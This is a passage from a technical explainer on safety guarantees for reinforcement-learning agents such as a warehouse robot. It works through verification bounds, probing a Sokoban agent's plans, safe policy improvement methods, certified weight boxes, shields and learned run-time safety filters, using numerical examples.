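| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.400 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.382 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.649 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.131 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.540 | 53.4 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 13 or more guarantees nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, the loss would have to be about 0.0001, which is less than a thousandth of the smallest loss in the table. Measuring the loss to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence would take about 219 million steps, according to the sample-size formula in the 2021 paper.

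The models may still be good approximations of the real tasks. The distilled policies generally performed about as well as the originals, and on LunarLander the model's predicted return was within 0.04 of the real one. But this evidence comes from testing, so the failure probabilities, which are exact for the learned model, are only suggestive for the real task.

### States the data rarely include

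The bound is an average over the states the distilled policy visits, so a rare state hardly affects it. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in failure probability between two particular states that share a latent state. This bound equals the average bound multiplied by 1/f₁ + 1/f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of time the agent spends in each.

Suppose the warehouse robot had an excellent model, with an average bound of 0.0099. The robot spends 10% of its time in an empty aisle and 0.01% in the same aisle with a worker crouching at the far end, and the encoder gives both the same latent state. The bound on the difference between them is 0.0099 × (10 + 10,000), or about 99, so it places no limit on how much more dangerous the aisle with the worker is. The "unsafe" label does not help if it marks only actual collisions, because no collision has happened yet in either case.

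A new policy may also reach states that the old data covers poorly. *Deep SPI* illustrates this with a made-up environment in which the behaviour policy almost never enters one region. The learned model predicts a reward of 20 there, although all the real rewards in that region are negative. This error hardly changes the average loss, but the best policy according to the model goes straight to the region.

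Another problem is that a model can share a blind spot with the policy it checks if both use the same encoder. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value of such a check depends partly on how independent the model is of the system it evaluates. In Delgrange and colleagues' method, the model and the distilled policy use the same latent states.

The guarantee also covers only the distilled policy, so the engineer has to deploy that policy instead of the original. Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

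### Reading the features

Engineers can also try to find out what a network represents by training a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts a fact from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict from the latent state whether a person is in the aisle, the encoder has kept that information, though the policy may not use it. If the probe fails, the network may still store the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

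A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the agent's output. An engineer cannot conclude from a highlighted forklift that the robot is avoiding it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested explanations of Atari agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps. They changed the scene and checked whether the agent responded as the explanation predicted. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

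The SmolLM2 audit took its features from sparse autoencoders, which do not require a list of concepts in advance. People label the features afterwards, and a label is a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and observes the effect.

Such causal interventions give the strongest evidence that a network uses a feature. Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location and could partly redirect the agent by editing them.

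### An experiment with Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions to test whether an agent plans ahead. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it had to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Planning helps because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had a three-layer recurrent network and no explicit model of the game, and it trained for 250 million steps.

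The researchers guessed that the network stores a plan square by square. For each square, they trained probes to predict whether and from which direction the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would leave it. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones given the game board instead, so they were reading something the network had computed. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plan that the probes read became more accurate during the wait.

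To test whether the agent used this plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. During play, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. As a control, they added directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

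| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions worked much better than those from untrained probes in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan. But arbitrary changes based on untrained probes also sent the agent the long way in up to a third of cases, with large differences between probes, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is less impressive than it would look without this control.

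The levels were simple, and the researchers made them by rotating and reflecting only 25 original designs of each type. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that most of these levels do not require long-term planning. On standard hard levels, it found causal effects only with a more precise way of editing the network.

An engineer might use such a probe to reject a robot's plan before the robot carries it out, for example because the route passes through a forbidden area. But the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded often had flaws, such as missing steps, and a missing step could be the dangerous one. The method also worked partly because the network's layout matches the game's grid. A camera robot's latent state has no such correspondence to places in the warehouse.

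### When the weights change

A proof about a network holds for one set of weights. Suppose the engineer has proved that the two-neuron network keeps the robot below 1.6 m/s at every distance up to 10 m. An update then changes the weight on h₂ from −1 to −0.8. Beyond 1 m, the speed is now 0.8 + 0.2x, which exceeds the limit at distances above 4 m. A test at 2 m would not reveal this, because the speed there is only 1.2 m/s.

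Real updates change many weights at once. In the Atari experiments, a single update could change the preferred action in about 9% of states, so an engineer cannot assume an old proof still roughly holds. Probes can also go out of date if the update changes the encoder.

*Deep SPI* proves that data from the old policy still limit the error in a learned model's prediction of a new policy's return, as long as every action's probability grows by a factor of less than 1/γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an action with a probability of 0.400 must stay below about 0.404, whereas PPO's clipping at 1.2 leaves an incentive to raise it as far as 0.48. The limit on the error loosens quickly as the policy changes. If an action's probability grows by a factor of 1.005, the limit is already about twice as large as with no change.

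If the agent adapts through its context while its weights stay fixed, a proof about its policy still holds for the contexts it covered. But the context is part of the network's input, so the engineer has to bound it too, and a long record of experience adds many inputs.

The alternative is to repeat the check after each update. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each, so a complete check of its small networks could take up to six hours on one machine. This might be practical for a robot that receives new weights once a month. A robot that updates its weights every few seconds would instead need a certificate that covers a whole set of weights, and updates that stay within that set.

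## Limiting what an update may change

An update can lower an agent's return even when all the recorded experience supports the update. *Deep SPI* calls one version of this problem a confounding policy update. Suppose the warehouse robot's encoder gives two aisles the same latent state, and boxes stick out from the shelves in the second aisle. The robot is in the first aisle with probability 1 − ε and in the second with probability ε. Driving fast gives a reward of 2 in the first aisle and −2/ε in the second. Driving slowly gives a reward of 0 in both.

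With ε = 0.1, the penalty for driving fast in the second aisle is 20. The encoder does not separate the aisles, so the robot must behave the same way in both, and always driving fast gives an average reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. If the encoder separated them, the robot could drive fast only in the first aisle and average 1.8.

### Why the old data gave no warning

Suppose the old policy drives slowly on all but one in 1,000 visits, when it drives fast. Under this policy, the first aisle has a value of 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 and the second −0.001 × 20 = −0.02. An encoder trained on value estimates may not separate the two aisles, because their values differ by only 0.022 and separating them would barely reduce the training error.

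The robot drives fast in the second aisle about once in 10,000 visits. After 2,000 visits, it has probably driven fast in the first aisle about twice, and there is an 82% chance that it has never done so in the second. If it hasn't, fast driving looks like a reliable way to earn a reward of 2, and the update makes the robot drive fast in both aisles.

With much more data, the average reward for driving fast would approach −0.2 and the robot would go back to driving slowly, which avoids the loss but gives up the possible 1.8. The merged latent state was adequate for the old policy and became harmful only when the policy changed.

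### Testing a new policy on old data

One safeguard is to estimate a new policy's return from recorded data before the agent uses the policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a minimum expected return and a permitted probability of error, δ. Their algorithm either proposes a new policy or reports that it found no solution. The probability that it proposes a policy whose expected return is below the minimum is at most δ.

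The algorithm uses importance weighting to correct for the data coming from the old policy. Suppose the old policy turns left with probability 0.4 and the new one with probability 0.6. A left turn gives a return of 1 and a right turn gives 0, so the new policy's expected return is 0.6. Left turns make up only 40% of the old data, but each gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the weighted average return is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

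For a longer episode, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Ten left turns would give a weight of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Long episodes and large policy changes therefore require a lot of data.

Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the episodes to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If they tested two policies on the same data and accepted either, the probability of error could reach 2δ. They give three ways to compute a lower bound on the new policy's return. The strictest makes no assumption about how the weighted returns are distributed. The other two need less data, but their error rates can exceed δ.

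With δ = 0.05, the strict test approved a better policy for Mountain Car, a standard control task, after 900 episodes, or after 400 with a more careful search for the policy. The least conservative test approved one after as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, and never did so in a gridworld or in a simulation of targeted advertising based on a large company's data.

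The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change, and it weakens with each additional update. The original paper put the probability of at least one bad policy in k updates at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 updates, so it no longer guarantees anything about the series as a whole.

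An engineer could compensate by lowering δ to 0.00005 for each test, which keeps the total at 5% over 1,000 updates. The strict test depends on δ only through ln(2/δ), which rises from 3.7 to 10.6, so each test needs about 2.9 times as much data. A robot that makes 1,000 updates a month might manage this, but one that updates every few seconds could not complete hundreds of episodes between updates.

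### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a way to improve part of a policy without testing all of it. The method counts how often each action was taken in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must keep the old policy's probability of taking that action in that state.

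Suppose the old policy turns left at a junction with probability 0.1, goes straight with probability 0.4 and turns right with probability 0.5. The estimated values of these actions are 1, 2 and 3, but the estimate for left is unreliable because the data contain very few left turns. The new policy therefore keeps the probability of turning left at 0.1, even though left has the lowest estimate. It moves the 0.4 from going straight to turning right, which now has probability 0.9.

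A relaxed version can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so here it would always turn right. According to *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), only the strict version has a safety proof, although the relaxed one performed even better in its developers' benchmarks.

Counting fails with camera images because the robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Counting latent states instead would bring back the problem with the two aisles. The encoder would give both aisles the same latent state, so they would share a count, and many fast runs in the first aisle could push that count over the threshold even if the robot had never driven fast in the second.

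### Ratio limits and prediction losses

*Deep SPI* extends safe policy improvement to agents with a learned encoder. It replaces counts with a limit on how much an update may change each action's probability in any state. The new probability divided by the old one must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, as in the earlier PPO example.

The method also trains a world model on the latent states and measures two errors, each averaged over the situations the old policy visits. The reward loss is the difference between the predicted and actual reward. The transition loss is the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state.

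These losses favor an encoder that separates the aisles. If the aisles share a latent state, the world model must predict the same reward for driving fast in both. If it predicts 2, it is wrong by 22 in the second aisle. Under the old policy, this error occurs once in 10,000 visits and adds only 0.0022 to the average reward loss, but separating the aisles can remove it.

The ratio limit gives the encoder time to do so. If an action's probability can grow by at most 1% per update, raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 625 updates. With a limit of 20%, it takes 35. Along the way, the robot gathers more experience of driving fast in the second aisle, but it receives a penalty of 20 each time.

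*Deep SPI* proves four results about these limits and losses.

| Result | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy improvement | Values never fall and approach the best possible | Finite states and actions, exact advantages, data from every state, the best update within the limits |
| Model accuracy | The world model's prediction of the new policy's return has a bounded error | Ratios below 1/γ, episodes that end, similar predictions for nearby latent states |
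| Safe policy improvement | The real gain is at least the predicted gain minus an error term | As for model accuracy, and the encoder stays fixed during the update |
| Representation quality | Situations with similar latent states have similar values, with a stated probability | As for model accuracy, but the encoder may change |

The error term in the third result is

E = T × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) × [ 1/(1/ρ − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ]

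T is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the reward and transition losses, and ρ is the largest probability ratio. K measures how sharply the model's values change between nearby latent states.

Suppose γ = 0.99, episodes last 100 steps on average, and no action's probability grows by more than 0.5%. The model predicts transitions perfectly, but its reward predictions are wrong by 0.001 on average. Then E = 100 × 0.00101 × (199 + 100), or about 30. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees a real gain only if the model predicts a very large one. Reducing E to 1 would require an average reward error of about 0.00003.

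### The maze and Atari tests

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, modifies PPO. It subtracts the two weighted prediction errors from each action's advantage, so the update favors an action less where the model predicts badly. With an advantage of 0.20, errors of 0.05 and 0.10, and a weight of 0.5 on each error, PPO uses 0.20 − 0.025 − 0.05 = 0.125. The errors also train the encoder. Putting them inside PPO's clipped objective removes the incentive for encoder updates to push the policy past the ratio limits.

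DeepSPI does not enforce those limits strictly, because it relies on PPO's clipping, which failed to keep the ratios within range in the Atari collapses described earlier. It also does not calculate E or reject updates whose predicted gain is too small, whereas the method of Thomas and colleagues rejects policies that fail its test.

The researchers first tested DeepSPI in a maze that reproduces the problem with the two aisles. The agent received raw pixels as input and went to an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one 20%. At the end of either corridor, moving right gave a reward of 1. Moving up gave a reward of about 5.3 in the upper corridor and about −47 in the lower one.

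| Behaviour at the end of the corridor | Return from the start |
|---|---|
| Up in both corridors | −1.09 |
| Right in both corridors (PPO) | 4.8 |
| Up in the upper corridor, right in the lower (DeepSPI) | 8.0 |

The agents' results are medians of ten runs. PPO's encoder merged the ends of the two corridors, while DeepSPI's kept them apart. But PPO settled on the cautious policy rather than the harmful one, whose return is −1.09. The experiment therefore shows that a poor representation can keep an agent from improving. It does not show that DeepSPI prevents a harmful update that PPO would have made.

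In tests on 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game, DeepSPI had better overall scores than both PPO and PPO with the two prediction losses simply added. It predicted transitions better than PPO with the added losses, but the two did not differ significantly in predicting rewards. A DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes on average, compared with 17 for PPO.

*Deep SPI* is too generous in describing its Atari results as preserving the properties of safe policy improvement. The researchers used the clipping range that the theory requires, about 0.01, only in the maze. In the Atari games, they used the default settings of a standard PPO program, which include a much wider range. They also trained the policy entirely on experience generated by the world model, which is closer to the situation in the third theorem. That version learned in several games, but its median score was below PPO's.

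### What a guarantee about return permits

Even a perfect guarantee of safe policy improvement allows some dangerous updates. If the penalty for driving fast in the second aisle were 10 instead of 20, the robot's return from driving fast in both aisles would be 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. The update would raise the return above zero, so every method described so far could allow it, even though the robot would hit boxes on one visit in ten.

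If an accident is rarer but more severe, the average loss can be too small for a guarantee on return to prevent the update. In the original example, driving fast in both aisles has an average return of 2(1 − ε) − 2 = −2ε. With ε = 0.001, an accident carries a penalty of 2,000, but the average loss is only 0.002. A guarantee that allows the return to fall by 0.01 would permit the update.

A limit on average cost can also be met even if the robot sometimes drives fast past overhanging boxes. A rule that it must never do so therefore needs a guarantee about its actions in particular states.

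### A box of certified weights

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) offers such a guarantee for an agent that has learned one task and must adapt to another. An engineer supplies a rule that labels each action in each state of the old task as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a forbidden state at the next step. SafeAdapt then searches for a range around each of the policy network's weights. For every combination of weights within these ranges, the most probable action must be safe in every state the rule covers.

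In the two-neuron example, the controller computes the speed as h₁ − h₂ and must keep it at or below 1.6 m/s at any distance up to 10 m. At 10 m, h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 9. If only the weight on h₂ can change, it may rise from −1 to at most −0.933, because 10 − 0.933 × 9 ≈ 1.6. The earlier update raised this weight to −0.8, so the algorithm would clip it to −0.933.

If both weights can change, they must share the safety margin. Let the weight on h₁ rise by up to α and the weight on h₂ by up to β. The speed at 10 m is then at most 1 + 10α + 9β, so 10α + 9β must not exceed 0.6. The largest box of allowed increases has α = 0.03 and β = 0.033, which halves the range of the second weight. In a network with thousands of weights, each may have very little room to change.

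SafeAdapt searches for the box with the largest volume. It checks each candidate with interval bound propagation, applied to ranges of weights instead of ranges of inputs. The bounds are loose, which can make the certified box smaller than necessary. During adaptation, PPO updates the weights as usual, and the algorithm clips each weight back into its range after every step. The proof covers the whole box in advance, so no update needs a new proof.

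### Why the threshold is M/(1 + M)

The most likely action can switch abruptly when the weights change slightly, so it is awkward to optimise. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability of all safe actions, which changes smoothly. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M/(1 + M) guarantees that the most likely action is safe.

The proof compares the most likely safe action with the most likely unsafe one. If M safe actions have a total probability above M/(1 + M), their average probability is above 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1 − M/(1 + M) = 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most likely action.

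With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. An example from Anisimov and colleagues shows that below this threshold, the total does not determine the answer.

| Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Safe total | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe |

The second policy has a higher safe total but chooses the unsafe action. An optimiser that only raised the total could therefore make the policy less safe, so SafeAdapt requires the total to stay above the threshold throughout the box. SafeAdapt uses the largest M in any state, which makes the test stricter than necessary in states with fewer safe actions. The first row contradicts a proposition in the paper that every total at or below the threshold means an unsafe choice.

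### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), whose penalty for changing important weights is

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to the old policy, and λ sets the overall strength. The penalty does not fix a maximum distance. If the new task pulls on a weight with constant strength g, the weight settles at a distance of g/(λF) from its old value. In the speed controller, with λF = 10, a pull of 0.5 moves the weight on h₂ by 0.05 and the speed stays below the limit. A pull of 1 moves it by 0.1, and the speed at 10 m reaches 1.9 m/s.

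In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The researchers trained each agent on the old task, then trained it further until it chose a safe action in every state where an unsafe one existed. They then adapted it to the new task, in which the holes or apples are in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs.

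| Environment | Method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | No adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Unconstrained PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | No adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
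| Poisoned Apple | Unconstrained PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, unconstrained PPO still chose safely in 88% of the critical states, but only 10% of its episodes were safe because its route passed through states where it chose unsafely. In Poisoned Apple, the other two methods also made unsafe choices in some states, but they never reached those states during the test, so ordinary episodes would not have revealed those choices.

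The certificate protects safety but not performance on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on that task fell by more than half, to the same level as unconstrained PPO's. The comparison with EWC is limited because the researchers report only one penalty strength, λ = 5,000, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the old behaviour.

On larger Frozen Lake grids, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task but began to lose some ability to learn. On an 8 × 8 grid, it solved the new task in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for both other methods. On the old task, the share of critical states with a safe choice fell to 49% for unconstrained PPO and 79% for EWC. (The reported averages and standard deviations on this grid fit eight runs better than the stated ten.)

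### What the box does not cover

SafeAdapt's guarantee requires a finite list of states and actions, which a program can generate for a small grid but not for a robot that uses a camera. Each critical state must also have at least one safe action. If a moving robot needs 2 m to stop and an obstacle is 1 m away, no action is safe. The engineer would have to label driving on as unsafe while there is still room to brake, which requires knowing the stopping distance.

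The guarantee applies only when the agent takes its most likely action. With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75, so a policy that passes can still give an unsafe action a probability of almost 25%. PPO samples actions from its policy during training, so an agent exploring this way on the old task could take an unsafe action even with its weights inside the box.

The labels also describe only the old task. If the holes move, an action that was safe before may now lead into one, and SafeAdapt does not stop the agent from falling in while it learns this. The method suits a robot that learns to work in a second warehouse and then returns to the first. It does not protect the robot while it first explores the second warehouse, or in the first warehouse if someone moves the shelves. It also does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can do the new task well.

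### Stability with learned dynamics

Another approach limits updates by predicting where the new policy will take the robot. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with a safe but limited policy and an approximate model of the robot. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction, to learn how the real robot differs from the approximate model. A new policy may operate only in a region where a Lyapunov function falls at every step, even in the worst case within the margin of error.

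For example, the docking robot's error grows by 20% per step and its weak actuator can remove at most 1 m per correction, so the true limit for recovery is 5 m. At first, the growth rate is known only to be between 10% and 30%. The robot must plan for 30%, which gives a certified limit of 3.3 m. Data gathered within that limit narrow the growth rate to between 18% and 22%, which raises the certified limit to 4.5 m. The robot can keep raising the certified limit in this way without crossing the true limit.

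Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified region always lies inside the true one and exploration never leaves it. The proof assumes that the robot observes its full state, that the margins of error are correct, and that the dynamics change smoothly from one state to the next. The engineer must also supply a Lyapunov function and a safe starting policy. If a policy update makes the certified region smaller, the robot can go back to the previous policy.

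The researchers tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But to learn faster, they used narrower margins of error than the proof requires. These margins make an error unlikely at any one state, but an error somewhere in the region could still be likely.

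Berkenkamp and colleagues' method checks the Lyapunov condition on a grid and adds a safety margin for the states between grid points. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 checks, and a machine with six needs a trillion. SafeAdapt also needs a complete list of states, but it does not need a model of the dynamics beyond what the labels contain. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues' method can prove that the machine will remain safe over many steps, while SafeAdapt's labels cover only the next step unless the engineer extends them.

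### When the encoder changes too

A guarantee can still hold after the encoder changes if it refers only to the agent's inputs and actions. The test by Thomas and colleagues compares the probabilities that two policies assign to recorded actions, so it works regardless of how the new network computes them. SafeAdapt's box includes every layer of the policy network. Updates within the box may change the latent states, but the most likely action in each listed state remains safe.

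Guarantees about latent states are more fragile than guarantees about measured states, because an encoder update can change what a latent state represents. An engineer who applied Berkenkamp and colleagues' method to a latent state would have to recompute the margins of error and the Lyapunov function after each such update.

*Deep SPI* allows the encoder to change only in its fourth result. If two situations have the same latent state after the update, their values differ by at most a chosen tolerance, except with probability

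p = 4 (L_R + γ × K × L_P) / [ tolerance × (1/ρ − γ) ]

With the same numbers as before and a tolerance of 1, p is about 0.8, so the guarantee holds with only 20% probability. This probability depends on how often the old policy visits each situation. If a person appears in one image in 10,000, all the images with people could fall among the exceptions unless p is below 0.0001. A p that low would require an average reward error of about one ten-millionth. Even then, the result would keep the person distinct from an empty aisle only if the two had different values.

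An engineer could avoid these complications by freezing the encoder and letting the robot update only the later layers. The numbers in the latent state would then keep their meaning, and the third result in *Deep SPI* could apply. But if the frozen encoder merges the two aisles, the robot can never learn to drive fast in only one of them.

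## Monitoring and overriding the agent at run time

An engineer can also let the agent learn freely and check each action just before it takes effect. This can provide a safety guarantee that holds after any update to the agent's weights, because the guarantee does not depend on how the agent chose the action. However, the check must be correct, and a safe alternative must still be available when it rejects an action.

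### A shield for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. In one example, an agent learns to save energy in a hot-water tank by opening and closing the inflow valve. Under the rule, the level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The model contains only the flow rates, which are 1 to 2 litres per second in when the valve is open and 0 to 1 litre per second out.

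An algorithm treats the problem as a game. At each step, the environment picks any water level the model allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the controller may close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening it above 93 litres, because 94 + 6 would reach the 100-litre limit. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

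A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. If it replaces actions, the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden ones, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule if the model is correct, and that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the model.

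If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres per second, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. The algorithm also counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. The shield would therefore allow every action from then on, although an engineer would probably prefer it to raise an alarm and switch to a safe default.

### Switching to the brakes

In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine only as long as a simple, verified controller could still take over safely. The F-15's limiter similarly handed control back to the conventional system. For the warehouse robot, the simple controller might just brake.

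Suppose the robot chooses a speed every half second, and its brakes reduce the speed by 1 m/s each second. From a speed of v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop. The last column assumes a slick floor that halves the braking force. (The table ignores the time the robot needs to speed up.)

| Proposed speed | Travel in the next half second | Braking distance | Total | Total on a slick floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
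| 1.0 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 1.50 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.125 m | 1.875 m | 3.00 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 3.00 m | 5.00 m |

With an obstacle 2.5 m away, the switching rule accepts 1.5 m/s and refuses 2.0 m/s. After half a second at 1.5 m/s, the obstacle is 1.75 m away. If the agent proposes 1.5 m/s again, the robot would need 1.875 m to travel for another half second and then stop, so the rule applies the brakes immediately and the robot stops 0.625 m short of the obstacle.

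Mootz and colleagues use the same kind of rule in their maze and prove that it keeps working. They call a state recoverable if the backup controller can avoid every forbidden state from there and reach a state where it stays safe. When the backup acts in a recoverable state, the next state is also recoverable because it is the next point on the same braking path. The robot can therefore leave the recoverable states only if the rule wrongly accepts an action.

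The rule will trigger the brakes too late if its numbers are wrong. On the slick floor, the robot would need 2.25 m to stop once the brakes took over, but the obstacle would be only 1.75 m away. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s would cover 2 m during the half second of driving and 1.5 seconds of braking, so the robot would need 3.875 m of free space instead of 1.875 m.

### Learning which states are beyond rescue

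Nobody can write a braking formula for a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead learn the unsafe states from images. They train a world model on recorded images and actions, and label the images that show a failure. A classifier then learns to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model finds the states from which failure is unavoidable:

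V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

Suppose a robot arm is about to lift an open bag of sweets, and the current margin is 0.6. A sharp pull leads to a state with a margin of 0.3, which is still positive because nothing has spilled yet. But every action from there leads to a spill with a margin of −0.4, so the value of that state is −0.4. A slow lift leads to a state with a value of 0.5. The filter allows the slow lift and replaces the sharp pull with the action that has the highest value. Unlike a return, which adds up rewards, this value is the lowest margin reached, so later success cannot make up for a spill.

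In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe sequence, the learned value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. They trained a deliberately poor policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it never learned that lifting the bag by the wrong end causes a spill. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of only one sweet each. The filter did not hinder a good policy.

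The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but the world model mispredicted how they would move. They acknowledge that their practical method has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

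A filter may also detect danger without being able to prevent it. In the experiment with the pan of wax, Kim and colleagues' camera-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its learned fallback usually left the pan on the hotplate. A verified backup controller would avoid this problem, if engineers can build one for the task.

Most of these filters also learn one fixed set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter on many possible constraints, so a user can specify a new constraint at run time with an example image.

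### Detecting unfamiliar states

A filter that relies on a world model can fail where the model lacks data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. The training data never included the car entering one of the forbidden regions. For actions that would take the car into that region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere.

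The remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much their predictions disagree. The predictions tend to agree where the networks have data and diverge where they have none. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure, so it steers the agent away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. Randomness in the outcome does not by itself cause disagreement. If every network predicts that a box is equally likely to fall left or right, the outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree, so the situation counts as familiar.

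They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. "Total uncertainty" in the table is a cruder measure that does not separate disagreement from randomness.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
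| Latent filter with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The disagreement measure halved the failure rate, but the arm still failed in one run out of five. Seo and colleagues point out that a world model can be wrong in familiar situations too.

Results also depend on the detector's inputs. In a version of the car test whose training data contained no unsafe states, a filter that checked only whether the latent state looked familiar detected 56% of the unsafe states. A filter using the disagreement measure, which also takes the action into account, detected 95%. The likely reason is that the world model maps unfamiliar situations to familiar-looking latent states.

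### Setting the threshold

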